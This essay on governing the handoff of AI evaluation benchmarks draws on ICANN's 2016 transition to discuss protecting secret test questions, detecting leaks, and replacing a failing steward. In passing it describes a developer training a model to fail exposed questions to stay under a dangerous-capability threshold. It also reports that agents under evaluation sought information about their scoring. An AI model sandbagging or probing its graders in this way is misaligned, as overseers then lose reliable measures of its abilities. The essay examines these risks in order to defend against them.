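The invented cyber test has 60 hidden programs with planted flaws. One team could keep the programs and run the test, then pass the model's answers to a second team, which would keep the answer key and score them. That way, no single person could leak both the programs and the key. Cruz and Aji also assign writing the rules and writing the final report to separate people, and they bar question writers from entering models.

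This separation protects the answers better than the questions. A developer with a stolen program can search it for the flaw, and OpenAI could probably have hired mathematicians to solve the 50 problems whose solutions Epoch held back. For Tier 4, the hardest set, Epoch withheld 20 of 48 problems entirely, which is safer.

Each time someone opens a program, the system should record who it was, when and why. A third person, who cannot open the programs, should compare this log with the schedule of tests. An incident at the evaluation group METR suggests that a log is of little use if nobody reads it. In March 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR (2026) explained that the theft did not stand out because its staff were accustomed to heavy usage and odd error messages. A steward with 60 programs and a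 few scheduled tests a month can spot misuse more easily, since any unscheduled access is suspicious.

In a separate incident, METR accidentally exposed a way into a database of unpublished results. The database was supposed to hold only results from public models, but some sensitive material had got in by mistake. METR believes no attacker reached it. Hidden questions should therefore be stored on a system that runs no public services, rather than behind a filter on one that does.

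Rotation limits the damage from leaks that nobody notices. If the steward replaces 15 of the 60 programs every quarter, each is in use for a year, and one that leaks at a random moment will stay in use for another six months on average. The steward can publish the retired programs with their answers. Outsiders would see every question, though up to a year late, and could report mistakes or complain that the test had favoured someone.

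Cruz and Aji propose a faster version, in which organisers release all the questions after each round of testing. Nobody has tried their full scheme yet. It suits an annual competition better than a steward that tests new models every month, because the steward would need a complete new set of questions each time.

### A reserve set that no funder sees

Suppose a developer has paid for part of a test and can see 200 of its questions. The steward has kept another 200 of equal difficulty hidden. The developer's model scores 80% on the visible questions and 60% on the hidden ones.

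The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points, for the exposed score and √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 3.5 points, for the reserved score. The 20-point gap therefore has a standard error of √(2.8² + 3.5²), or about 4.5 points, and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 29 points. If exposure made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 tests.

The score on the exposed questions almost certainly overstates what the model can do, so the steward should report the score on the reserved questions, 60% give or take 7 points. The model may have memorised some of the exposed answers. If it can solve 60% of such questions without having memorised them, and has memorised a share *m* of the exposed ones, it scores *m* + 0.6(1 − *m*) on the exposed set, which is 80% when *m* is a half.

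The gap doesn't show that anyone cheated, because the developer may have trained on the questions deliberately, accidentally picked up a copy from the internet, or chosen the version of its model that did best on them. Equal scores wouldn't rule out cheating either, since both sets might have leaked.

The calculation also depends on the two sets being equally hard. The steward should assign questions to the sets at random and then test models from developers that have seen neither set. If those models also score 20 points lower on the reserved questions, exposure probably isn't the cause of the gap.

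A developer that wants its model to stay below a pass mark could do the opposite and use its access to train the model to fail the exposed questions. The model might then score 30% on those and 60% on the reserve, so a steward of a test for dangerous abilities has to look for gaps in either direction between the two scores.

The reserve also has to be big enough. With only 20 reserved questions, the same 20-point gap would have a standard error of about 11 points, and chance could explain it. FrontierMath has this problem. The scores below come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the standard errors follow from the number of problems.

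| OpenAI model and set | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on held-out problems | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | 7.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 | 14 points |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 | 13 points |

Epoch read the GPT-5.2 result as "no evidence of over-fitting" and noted that neither GPT-5.4 gap was statistically significant. Both statements are fair, but in Tiers 1–3 the true advantage on the problems OpenAI had been given could be anywhere from nothing to about 25 points. In Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems OpenAI had not been given, which suggests that those problems are easier. If so, the difference in difficulty could hide a real benefit from exposure. Scores for other companies' models on the same two groups of problems would help show whether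 one group is easier.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes simulations in which making every test private reduced the distortion from gaming on some benchmarks but increased it on others.

### Digital fingerprints and outside reviewers

Outsiders may also suspect that a steward changed its questions after seeing the scores. To address this, the steward can publish a hash of each question before the test. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. When the steward later releases a question, anyone can recalculate its hash and check whether it matches the published one.

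Cruz and Aji suggest one hash for the whole encrypted set. A separate hash for each question is more useful if the steward rotates questions, because the steward can then prove that program 37 is unchanged without revealing the other 59. The steward should add random text to each file before hashing it, or a developer with a suspected copy could confirm that it is real by hashing it. If the steward corrects a question, it publishes a new hash with the date and the reason.

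According to Scientific American, eleven mathematicians used a related method in early 2026 for First Proof, a challenge that gave AI systems problems from the mathematicians' own research. They uploaded encrypted solutions that would unlock just before midnight on 13 February.

A hash proves that a question hasn't changed, but not that it was sound or that nobody had seen it. To check those things, the steward needs outside reviewers to read a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. They should solve each question before they see the answer key, and inspect the access log and the funding contracts. The agreement should prohibit them only from disclosing live questions. It should not let a funder hide its name, as OpenAI's contract with Epoch did for a time.

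A clean review offers some reassurance, but it can miss bad programs. If four of the 60 programs were bad, a random sample of 30 would miss all four about 6% of the time.

Some tests don't need a secret answer key. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved at launch, so there were no solutions to steal. A proof checker verifies the answers. The closest cyber equivalent would be a search for unknown flaws in real software, but publishing those questions would encourage attacks.

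### Testing a model without showing it the questions

Every test of a closed model puts another copy of the questions on its developer's computers, where the model runs. When Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, even the 20 held-out problems went to OpenAI's servers. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI looked at them, but outsiders cannot check.

The usual protection is a contract. The rules for *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, forbid a model's operator from training on the private questions or keeping them beyond temporary logs. Without an adequate guarantee, the test should not go ahead. A steward can choose which computers run an open-weight model. Epoch ran a DeepSeek model on another company's servers for data security, but so many requests failed that it tested only a sample of 100 problems.

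*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a technical alternative in which the developer sends its encrypted model and the tester sends its encrypted questions to a secure enclave, a computer whose chips keep everything in memory encrypted. The chips sign a hash of the software, so both sides can check what will run before they send anything. After the test, the enclave releases only the agreed results and shuts down. In a pilot, the non-profit AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate reserve prompts that no model had processed before.

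The pilot still relied on trust in Google. An enclave is secure as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude, but here the cloud provider also owned the model under test. A steward could reduce this risk by renting the enclave from a company that has no model in the test. Google's services also verified the signed report, and nobody outside the company could inspect all of its code. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge these last two weaknesses.

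METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 AI agents under evaluation sought information about how they were scored. A steward must therefore also protect its material from the systems it tests. The answer key and scoring software should be on a machine the model cannot reach.

### Moving the secrets in a handoff

A government should first check that it has the right to hand over the questions. Epoch could not have passed its commissioned problems to a successor without OpenAI's written permission. If contractors or companies helped write a test, their contracts should let the government transfer both the questions and the confidentiality agreements that protect them to a new steward.

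It then needs a list of every copy. Besides the main archive, the questions will be in backups, contractors' drafts, reviewers' notes and transcripts of past tests. Some copies will be where they shouldn't be. The key that attackers stole from METR was on a researcher's personal cloud server.

On transfer day, one person from each side should move the encrypted files and compare their hashes with the published ones. The new steward then creates its own encryption keys, and the old office's passwords stop working immediately. The old office deletes its copies, except any the handoff agreement requires it to keep, which the new steward records in its log.

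Former staff and contractors are harder to deal with. The steward can ask them to return or delete their copies and confirm this in writing, but it can't verify that they have, and they may still remember the questions. People also move to jobs where the questions would be valuable. Besiroglu left Epoch to co-lead Mechanize, a company that makes benchmarks and training data for AI developers, and still advises Epoch. There is no suggestion that he misused any FrontierMath problems, but a steward's security shouldn't depend on everyone being honest.

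The safest course is to treat a question as exposed if any former insider has seen it. Suppose the access log shows that former insiders opened 44 of the 60 questions, and that those now working for developers or their suppliers opened 14 of the 44. The steward should replace those 14 before it tests another model, and the other 30 in the next two quarterly rotations. If the log is incomplete, the steward has to assume former insiders saw all 60.

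The new steward should also write a fresh set of hidden questions that nobody from the old office has seen. When it tests the next closed model on both sets, a much higher score on the old questions could be the first sign of a copy that the list missed.

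## Overseeing the steward and replacing it if it fails

Once a government has handed a test's secret questions to a new steward, it has little power over that steward. Somebody still has to notice if the steward stops replacing leaked programs or starts to favour a funder, and move the work elsewhere if it won't improve. The US government had to plan for this problem when it gave up its contract over the internet's central address lists in 2016. It left behind unusually elaborate arrangements, which can now be judged on ten years of results.

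### What the US government controlled

Computers find each other on the internet by number. People prefer names such as example.org, so the domain name system translates names into numbers. The root zone file, at the top of the system, lists every ending, such as .com, .org and .uk, and the computers that hold each ending's records. Someone has to maintain this file, hand out blocks of numbers to the five regional registries that distribute them, and record the codes that internet software relies on. Engineers call these jobs the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority.

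The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* explained that no statute gave the US government authority over the domain name system. The government had, however, paid for much of the early network. In 1998 it handed management of the system to ICANN, a new non-profit in California, but kept some control by having ICANN work under contract to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. ICANN processed each request to change the root zone file, NTIA, which never refused a change, authorised it, and Verisign, the company that runs .com, edited the file.

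NTIA's leverage over ICANN came mainly from the contract's end date. According to BTW Media, a technology news site, NTIA could inspect ICANN's work, rewrite the requirements and look for another operator when the contract ran out. In 2012 it cancelled a competition for the contract because no bid met its requirements, then held another. ICANN won, but it knew roughly when NTIA would next decide whether to keep it.

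### Conditions and a movable deadline

In March 2014 NTIA announced that it planned to give up this role and asked ICANN to organise the drafting of a transition plan. The plan had to have broad support, strengthen multistakeholder decision-making, keep the domain name system secure and stable, meet the needs of users of the IANA services, and keep the internet open. NTIA also ruled out any plan that would replace NTIA with a government or an intergovernmental organisation.

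The contract was due to end on 30 September 2015. The groups working on numbers and software codes finished their proposals in January 2015, perhaps because outside bodies already had agreements with ICANN about this work. The group working on names took longer. ICANN handled names itself, so the group had to choose between creating a new oversight body and trusting ICANN under stricter rules.

People active in ICANN also insisted on new ways to hold its board to account before the contract ended. They tested their ideas against 38 imagined crises, including insolvency and capture by governments, according to a 2022 review by Drazek, Carter and colleagues, who had all worked on the transition.

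In May 2015 NTIA asked how much time the groups needed. They estimated they needed until at least September 2016, so NTIA extended the contract by a year. *An Update on the IANA Transition* noted that NTIA could add up to three more years if necessary. NTIA approved the plan in June 2016. Four states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge denied their request, and the contract expired at the end of September.

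NTIA therefore had both conditions and a date, and could move the date without interrupting the service. Even so, the researcher Farzaneh Badii complained of time pressure in a December 2016 discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *A post IANA transition ICANN* (2016), while Steven del Bianco of the trade association NetChoice thought the approaching end of President Obama's term had helped the groups finish. They may both be right. An AI office could also combine conditions with a movable date by negotiating extension options before it announces the date.

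ICANN and Verisign also ran the new system, without NTIA's approval step, alongside the old one for 90 days to check that both produced identical files. The earlier handoffs had no parallel run like this. However, comparing two files is much easier than comparing two sets of AI scores, because any difference between the files is an error.

### The powers that replaced the contract

The plan created a legal association called the Empowered Community. Its five members are the ICANN groups that represent the number registries, the managers of country domains such as .uk, those with an interest in general domains such as .com, individual users, and governments. Together they can enforce the following powers in a California court:

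- They can reject ICANN's budgets and its operating and strategic plans.
- They can reject ordinary changes to its bylaws, and changes to the "fundamental" bylaws need their approval.
- They can remove individual directors or the whole board, apart from the president.
- They can inspect ICANN's records.
- They can ask an independent panel to rule on whether the board has broken the bylaws.

Most of these powers need the support of three or four of the five groups. If the groups reject a budget, ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) provide for a caretaker budget that keeps the service running. This makes the veto more credible, since the groups would be unlikely to use one that might disrupt the internet.

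The day-to-day IANA work moved to a new non-profit, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which ICANN controls and funds. ICANN elects all five of PTI's directors. A small committee, made up mainly of organisations that run domains, monitors how well PTI manages domain names. The committee can press PTI to fix a problem but can't dismiss PTI.

The community can move the naming work to a different operator, but the route is long:

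1. If attempts to fix a serious problem fail, two policy councils, one for country domains and one for general domains, vote on whether to hold a special review.
2. If the review team recommends looking at other operators, both councils and ICANN's board vote on setting up a working group.
3. The working group can hold a competition and choose an operator.
4. Both councils and the board vote on that choice, and ICANN signs the new contract.

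This takes eight approvals. If each had an independent 90% chance, all eight would be granted about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). After a disastrous failure, the bodies would probably all agree, so the true chance would be much higher. It would be lower after a slow decline, when each body could find a reason to wait another year.

Regular reviews of PTI, held about every five years, can skip the first vote. The second review, in 2025, found PTI reliable and efficient, so nobody has yet had a reason to try the remaining steps toward replacing it.

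### How much confidence do insiders have?

The best evidence on ICANN's legitimacy comes from Jongen and Scholte's *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (2021). In 2018 and 2019, their team interviewed 467 insiders: 30 current or recent board members, 132 staff and 305 people who took part in ICANN's policy work. They asked each person to rate their confidence in ICANN from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high), and used the answers as a proxy for legitimacy.

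| Group | Average confidence, 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| Staff | 3.11 |
| Board | 3.00 |
| Policy participants | 2.45 |
| All insiders, weighted by group size | 2.54 |
| 62 internet governance specialists outside ICANN | 2.18 |

*ICANN Legitimacy* (Jongen and Scholte, 2019) gives early results on the spread behind these averages. About 47% of the policy participants had high or very high confidence, 43% had moderate confidence and 10% had low or very low confidence. Averages differed little between interest groups, at 2.58 for government participants, 2.45 for domain businesses and 2.39 for civil society, so no large group seems to have felt shut out.

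This is a respectable result for a body that makes contested decisions. But only 41% of the invited policy participants agreed to an interview, and people who had given up on ICANN had probably stopped attending, so they were less likely to be invited. In a parallel survey of 860 political and social leaders outside these circles, half gave no opinion of ICANN.

The survey also can't show how the transition affected ICANN's legitimacy, because it didn't compare confidence before and after 2016. People might have trusted ICANN as much or more while NTIA oversaw it.

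Participants' confidence in a steward is also a poor indicator of whether it has been captured. Jongen and Scholte (2022) found no connection between how unequal participants thought power was at ICANN and how legitimate they considered the organization. An AI steward that relied on satisfaction surveys could therefore lose its independence while its scores stayed high.

### European privacy law and slow decisions

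On a scale of 1 to 5, ICANN's insiders rated it 3.82 for opportunities to take part but 2.69 for making decisions on time.

ICANN's response to European privacy law shows why. ICANN's contracts required companies that sold domain names to publish each owner's name, address, phone number and email. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which became law in 2016 and took effect on 25 May 2018, made this illegal in many cases. Eight days before it took effect, ICANN's board adopted a temporary rule that hid most of the data. ICANN's community then started work on a permanent policy and finished the first phase in 2019, but in 2022 companies were still waiting for ICANN to put that phase into effect.

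Drazek and colleagues accept that ICANN could have acted sooner, but count the episode as a success because ICANN and its contractors avoided large fines and nobody tried to overturn the board's decision. That seems generous, given that ICANN had two years' warning. Although the slow track caused trouble because it had no deadline, the emergency rule worked, and it resembles the fast track that an AI steward needs for leaked questions.

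ICANN's board still has no fixed time limit for deciding on new policies. In May 2026 six groups that often disagree, including domain sellers, trademark lawyers and non-commercial users, asked it to decide within six months. One set of recommendations had been waiting since December 2024. In August the board refused to accept a fixed limit and offered regular progress reports instead, according to Domain Brief's *Alle GNSO-Gruppen verlangen verbindliche Fristen, das Board lehnt ab*, a German newsletter article. The board argued that some recommendations are more complex than others, which is true, but it could have set a longer limit for the complex ones.

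### Who stopped the .org sale?

The .org domain is mainly for charities and other non-commercial users. The non-profit Internet Society had run it since 2002 through a subsidiary, the Public Interest Registry. In 2019 ICANN removed the cap on .org prices, although more than 3,000 people had submitted comments opposing the change. That November the Internet Society announced it would sell the subsidiary to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for about $1.1 billion.

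According to *The IANA Transition at Five* (Rosenzweig, 2021), the buyer, Ethos, had ties to a former head of ICANN and planned to borrow $360 million for the purchase. Opponents feared that it would raise prices or cut services to pay the debt. More than 800 non-profits objected, as did ICANN's own committee for individual users, the UN human rights office and several members of Congress. ICANN had to decide whether to let the new owner take over its contract for .org.

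In April 2020, California's attorney general, who oversees non-profits registered in the state, wrote to ICANN raising serious legal doubts about the sale. ICANN's board rejected the sale fifteen days later.

Rosenzweig credits the attorney general. Rosenzweig was not neutral, because he had wanted a trial period before the government gave up its role and had done work connected with Verisign. Drazek and colleagues argue that the Empowered Community influenced the board through the threat of a challenge, without having to make one. They weren't neutral either, because they had helped design the system and Keith Drazek worked for Verisign.

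The attorney general's letter was probably decisive. The community had its powers throughout the months of protest, but the board acted only after the letter. Even the favourable review describes the board as choosing to "concede" when faced with the attorney general's intervention. The protests also mattered, because they helped bring the case to his attention.

He could intervene only because ICANN was still a California non-profit. Brazil and some other governments had wanted to free it from American law, but the transition had made it hard for ICANN to move by requiring approval from three-quarters of its directors and from the Empowered Community. An AI steward's founders should choose its legal home with the same care, and check that a court or charity regulator there can stop it from selling or giving away a test.

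ICANN's handling of .com prices gives more support to the worry about capture. In early 2020 it consulted on letting Verisign raise its wholesale price by 7% in four of the next six years, or about 31% compounded. Over 98% of the more than 9,000 comments were opposed. Staff delivered their summary on 26 March, and the next day ICANN's chief executive announced that he would sign the deal. In ICANN's defence, the US government had agreed to increases of this size in 2018, and many objectors traded in domain names, so higher prices threatened their profits. Even so, one day isn't long enough to weigh 9,000 comments, and ICANN would soon receive new money from Verisign under a related agreement.

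### The missing customer

BTW Media argues that the transition removed NTIA as a customer independent of the operator, ICANN, and that nobody replaced it. NTIA received ICANN's reports, decided whether to renew its contract and could prepare a competition by itself.

| What NTIA could do | Who can do it for names now |
|---|---|
| Monitor the operator | The customer committee, which can't dismiss it |
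| Decide at a set date whether the operator continues | Nobody alone; the contract renews every five years unless the community stops it |
| Hold a competition | A working group, after several votes |
| Sign with another operator | ICANN, which controls and funds the current one |

The weak point is the contract between ICANN and PTI. If ICANN cut PTI's budget and PTI's work suffered as a result, ICANN would have to enforce the contract over a failure it had caused. The businesses that depend on the service can complain, but they are not parties to the contract. The regional number registries are better off because they signed their own agreement with ICANN.

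Drazek and colleagues answer that the new system ended one country's special power over a worldwide service. BTW Media agrees that this was a real gain and doesn't want the US government back in charge. Under the old system, an administration could have threatened to end the contract for political reasons. For an AI test, that danger is at least as great as having no customer.

PTI has had no serious failure that would test either side's argument, so nobody knows whether the eight approvals would come quickly or at all. By 2022, the Empowered Community had not used any of its powers to challenge the board. The favourable review took this as a sign of satisfaction, but it could equally mean that the powers were too hard to use.

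### When silence counts as consent

Events in 2026 help show which of those readings is right. Before the transition, ICANN had promised regular outside reviews of matters such as its accountability and security, but it could cancel that promise at any time, so the community had the reviews written into the bylaws. On 3 May 2026 the board approved a bylaw change that would let it pause the reviews, according to the Number Resource Organization's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026).

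This was an ordinary bylaw change, so it would take effect unless the community rejected it. The committee for individual users petitioned against it, but no other group supported the petition by the 8 June deadline, according to ICANN's *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period* (2026).

Three days after the deadline, the community discussed separate changes to the timing of the PTI reviews. The fundamental bylaws require those reviews, so changing them needed at least three groups in favour and no more than one against. The chair explained that a group that did nothing would count as abstaining (ICANN, 2026). Silence would therefore help to block this change, whereas it had helped the board in the dispute over the pause.

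Suppose the board wants a change that would weaken oversight. All five groups oppose it, but each is busy and has only a 40% chance of acting before the deadline. If at least three groups must act to reject the change, they will manage it about 32% of the time, and the change will take effect the other 68%. If the change instead needs approval from three groups, it will never take effect.

The other groups may have had good reasons not to join the petition. Perhaps they were tired of reviews that led to little. Requiring approval for every change would also mean that useful changes could fail through inattention. An AI steward's charter should require approval for changes to the reporting duties, appeals, review dates and step-in rights (the legal rights to take a test back or give it to another steward), and leave the board free to change the rest.

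### How Britain took a laboratory back

Governments sometimes take work back. The National Physical Laboratory maintains Britain's measurement standards, such as those for time, length and mass. In 1995 the government hired the outsourcing company Serco to run it. The government still owned the laboratory, but Serco employed the staff through an operating company.

In November 2012 the science minister, David Willetts, announced that the government would not renew Serco's contract to run the laboratory. The government said it wanted universities as partners, to strengthen the laboratory's research, train postgraduates and build closer links with business. It did not accuse Serco of running the laboratory badly. A scandal over Serco's charges for tagging offenders became public in July 2013, too late to explain the decision.

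The contract was due to end in March 2014, but the government extended it until the end of that year. On 1 January 2015 the business department took over the operating company from Serco. The universities of Strathclyde and Surrey became the laboratory's partners.

This was easier than replacing PTI would be, because one owner could decide, the contract had an end date, and the staff came with the company. Similarly, the government could keep an AI test's name, as the earlier inventory suggested, own its questions, and license both to the steward for a fixed term. The staff who run the test should work in a separate unit with its own accounts, so that a new steward can take over the whole team.

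But Britain took more than two years to get from the announcement to the transfer, and Serco kept the laboratory running throughout. The case doesn't show how to remove an operator that has stopped doing its job, so a charter has to provide a faster process for that.

### What the charter should require

The steward's reporting duties can draw heavily on ICANN's bylaws, which require ICANN to publish most board decisions within two business days and, for important policies, each director's vote and the reasons. The board can withhold other material only by a three-quarters vote, and must give its reason in general terms. An AI steward should also publish a monthly count of leaks, errors, suspended tests and overdue corrections, without revealing any live test questions. If there are none, it should still report zeros, because readers couldn't tell what a missing report meant.

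Appeals need a deadline and a remedy. In 2016 Nu Dotco won an auction for the .web domain with a $135 million bid that Verisign had secretly financed. Afilias, a losing bidder, complained that this broke the auction rules. In May 2021 an independent panel found that ICANN had violated its own bylaws by failing to deal with the complaint, and sent it back to ICANN, whose board still hadn't decided it four months later. CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation* argues that applicants can win such cases without getting the domain they wanted.

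An AI appeals panel should therefore be able to order a correction or a new test, and should have to rule within 30 days. Any extra safeguards on the model should stay in force during the appeal, or developers near the pass mark would appeal just to gain time. People at risk from a model should also be able to appeal against a low score.

The cost of an appeal could deter outsiders. In the .web case, ICANN had to pay more than $1.1 million in panel costs and $450,000 of the other side's legal fees. A hospital group that might have to pay such a bill would probably not appeal, so the charter should cap what an outsider can be made to pay. The government should also appoint the panel before the handoff. ICANN promised a standing panel for its independent reviews but still listed it as unfinished five years after the transition.

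Each review should be scheduled from the end of the previous one. ICANN measured its five-year cycle for PTI from the start of each review, which left about three and a half years to act on the findings before the next review began. In 2026 the community proposed counting from the final report instead. Five years would be far too long for an AI test. A review every two years seems reasonable, with the first after one year.

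Step-in rights should depend on events that an outsider can check. These limits would suit the invented cyber test:

| Event | Time to put it right | If the steward fails |
|---|---|---|
| It can't pay its staff or becomes insolvent | None | A standby operator takes over at once |
| No valid version of the test is running | 30 days | The standby runs the test until the steward can |
| It misses two monthly reports in a row | 14 days | The government opens an inspection |
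| It ignores a ruling by the appeals panel | 30 days | The government can end the licence |
| One payer provides more than half its income for a year | 6 months | The government can end the licence |
| A standby operator can't run the test from the copy | 60 days | The steward pays for an outside team to repair the copy |

The licence should also end after five years unless the government renews it. If the government forgets to decide, the old terms should continue for up to a year, so that a missed signature doesn't stop the test, as one nearly stopped the CVE programme.

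### A copy that someone has tried to use

PTI has to keep a plan for transferring its work, and updated it in 2025. Such a plan can still leave out a password or a step that one engineer does from memory. BTW Media suggests rehearsing parts of a transfer, such as rebuilding a service from its records. A rehearsal for an AI test could go much further, because the standby can run the whole test without disturbing the official one.

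The standby should hold an encrypted copy of the questions, software, answer key and reference results. Two other organisations should each hold half of the decryption key, so that the standby can't read the hidden questions by itself. Once a quarter, everyone can compare the copy's hashes with the published ones to check that it is complete and up to date.

Once a year, the standby should also run a test from the copy. To avoid exposing live questions, it can use the 15 hidden programs that the steward is about to retire, together with the 30 public ones. The steward and the standby each run the same open-weight model 20 times on these 45 programs. If the model finds each flaw 30% of the time, each average has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 900), or about 1.5 points, and the difference between the two averages has one of about 2.2. A gap of more than 4 or 5 points would suggest that the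 copy is out of date or that the standby has set something up differently. (This assumes that the runs are independent.)

The rehearsal costs money and creates one more place from which questions could leak. A small steward might reasonably do without a standby for its public benchmarks, since anyone can copy those. Without a standby, however, hidden tests of dangerous abilities would depend on one organisation never failing.

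### Who could use these powers?

A right to replace the steward is worth little if its holders lack the will or resources to use it, or can't see what has gone wrong. Rosenzweig pointed out that the members of the Empowered Community are mostly part-time volunteers who depend on ICANN's staff for support. Even the committee that monitors PTI had trouble meeting. It needs all four members for a quorum, so one absence stopped it from deciding anything. In 2026, almost ten years after the committee began, the community was still voting on whether to allow alternates.

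Most decisions by the Empowered Community need the support of three or four of its five groups, so Rosenzweig overstated the problem in thinking that all of them had to agree. But even three groups can be hard to find when each group has other work and a failing service hasn't hurt it yet.

Overseeing and replacing a steward would be harder in AI. At the 2016 discussion of the transition, Izumi Okutani, who had worked on the proposals for numbers, doubted that the approach would work where participants did not share a goal. Everyone at ICANN wants the internet to function, and a broken root zone file would hurt nearly all of them within hours. But a developer whose model is about to fail a test might welcome a broken test. Developers should therefore be able to report a failing steward, but their votes should be neither necessary nor sufficient to replace it.

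The steward's board is also a poor choice, because it would have to admit its own failure. Insurers and large buyers have the money, but would act only if they used the results. Civil society groups may care more, but few could pay for experts to examine a secret test. An attorney general or charity regulator can act decisively, as the .org case showed, but usually only when someone has broken the law, and running an outdated test isn't illegal.

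That leaves the government as the most practical customer. It can own the name, receive confidential reports and keep a few staff who understand the test. It can also misuse its power, for example by threatening to replace a steward that has flagged a favoured company's model. The charter should therefore let the government step in only after one of the listed events, and an outside panel should confirm within 14 days that the event happened. The panel wouldn't have to judge the steward's performance, which would take months and invite lobbying.

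If ICANN's board acts on formal joint advice from governments and others challenge the decision, governments can't vote on the challenge, and a challenge that would have needed four supporters needs only three. Similarly, if an AI steward delayed a result because a minister asked it to, the ministry should have no say in any complaint about the delay.

Somebody else must also be able to start the process when the government won't. The charter could give this right to any two of three named groups, such as hospitals, insurers and a consumer organisation. Each would need a vetted expert who can inspect the hidden questions and the access log. Those experts and a small office might cost $500,000 a year, 2.5% of the $20 million budget used earlier. The money should come straight from the levy, so the steward can't cut the budget of the people who might try to have it replaced.

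## A worked decision for three AI evaluation standards

The advice so far often conflicts. A body that admits everyone tends to be slow, and a body that can keep secrets usually answers to a minister. A government choosing a steward has to decide which faults to accept. Scoring the candidates expresses that decision in numbers that other people can challenge.

Suppose the American government wants to hand over a protocol for reporting benchmark results, a public benchmark of harmful answers, and the secret cyber test from earlier sections. The handoffs, scores and weights are invented, but the protocol and the public benchmark are based on existing documents.

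Each candidate gets a score from 1 (a serious weakness) to 5 (a clear strength) on legitimacy, responsiveness, resistance to capture, security and steady funding. A candidate's total is the weighted average of its scores, with weights that add up to 100%. Most of these scores could reasonably be a point higher or lower. One point on a criterion weighted at 25% changes the total by 0.25, so a lead smaller than that is close to a tie.

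### A protocol for reporting results

NIST has already drafted much of the content. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 that covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed in March, and no final version seems to have appeared. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on that draft. Under this guide, evaluators should grade every model by the same criteria, but may adapt their prompts when measuring the most a model can do. They should record any changes they make to the protocol as they go, with the reason for each and its effect on the results. The guide does not cover how to interpret results.

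The invented protocol turns this advice into a one-page form with fields for the exact model version, the number of attempts, the time limit, the tools, every change made during testing, and the score with its standard error.

| Criterion and weight | ISO/IEC | International network | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy, 35% | 5: open committees with wide membership | 3: ten governments decide, others attend meetings | 2: non-profits and governments have no vote |
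| Responsiveness, 20% | 2: consensus is slow, as Europe's late AI standards suggest | 4: five months from a list of practices to a full guide | 4: already updates benchmarks |
| Resistance to capture, 25% | 3: many members, but companies can afford more meetings | 4: no company is a member | 2: developers pay dues and vote |
| Security, 5% | 1: drafts circulate widely | 3: government staff, but in ten places | 4: has kept test prompts private |
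| Steady funding, 15% | 4: many national bodies share the cost | 3: ten budgets, each open to cuts | 4: over 125 members |
| **Total** | **3.55** | **3.45** | **2.80** |

ISO/IEC's lead of 0.10 is too small to decide the choice, because moving three percentage points of weight from legitimacy to responsiveness would put the network ahead.

A tie like this is a good reason to split the work. MLCommons argues that bodies such as ISO should set broad objectives, while benchmarking organisations turn them into precise measures that can change quickly. MLCommons would benefit from that arrangement, but there is a precedent in Ada testing, which worked in a similar way. ISO/IEC could keep the list of what a report must contain, and the network could maintain the technical advice on how to complete one. That advice will need regular updates. For example, NIST has since used data from 22 models to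 illustrate a statistical method that often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

Whoever takes over should also publish the comments it receives, because without them outsiders can't easily tell whose advice changed a draft. Civil rights groups commented on NIST's draft in a *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), but the American centre did not plan to publish the feedback.

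### A public benchmark of harmful answers

AILuminate is the example to follow here. For each language, MLCommons has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test. It grades a model "Good" if the model gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating answers as a reference system, "Fair" above 1.5 times and "Poor" above three times.

Whoever chooses the reference system therefore controls the pass mark. Suppose the reference system gives violating answers to 2% of prompts and the model being graded gives them to 2.8%. The model's rate is 1.4 times the reference rate, so it is graded "Good". If the steward switches to a safer reference system with a rate of 1%, the same model's rate becomes 2.8 times the reference rate and its grade drops to "Fair". A government should treat a new reference system as a change to the pass mark, even if the steward presents it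 as routine maintenance.

The benchmark also needs further development. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. MLCommons has a draft benchmark for such attacks, but its report does not name the models tested, so buyers can't use it to choose between them.

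The candidates for a government benchmark built on these lines are MLCommons, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and an invented multistakeholder non-profit.

| Criterion and weight | MLCommons | AI Verify Foundation | New non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy, 25% | 3: open working group, but non-profits can't vote | 2: belongs to one foreign government | 4: people at risk would have votes, but it has no record |
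| Responsiveness, 25% | 4: already adding languages and attacks | 3: existing team with other tools to maintain | 3: has to hire first, and many interests slow decisions |
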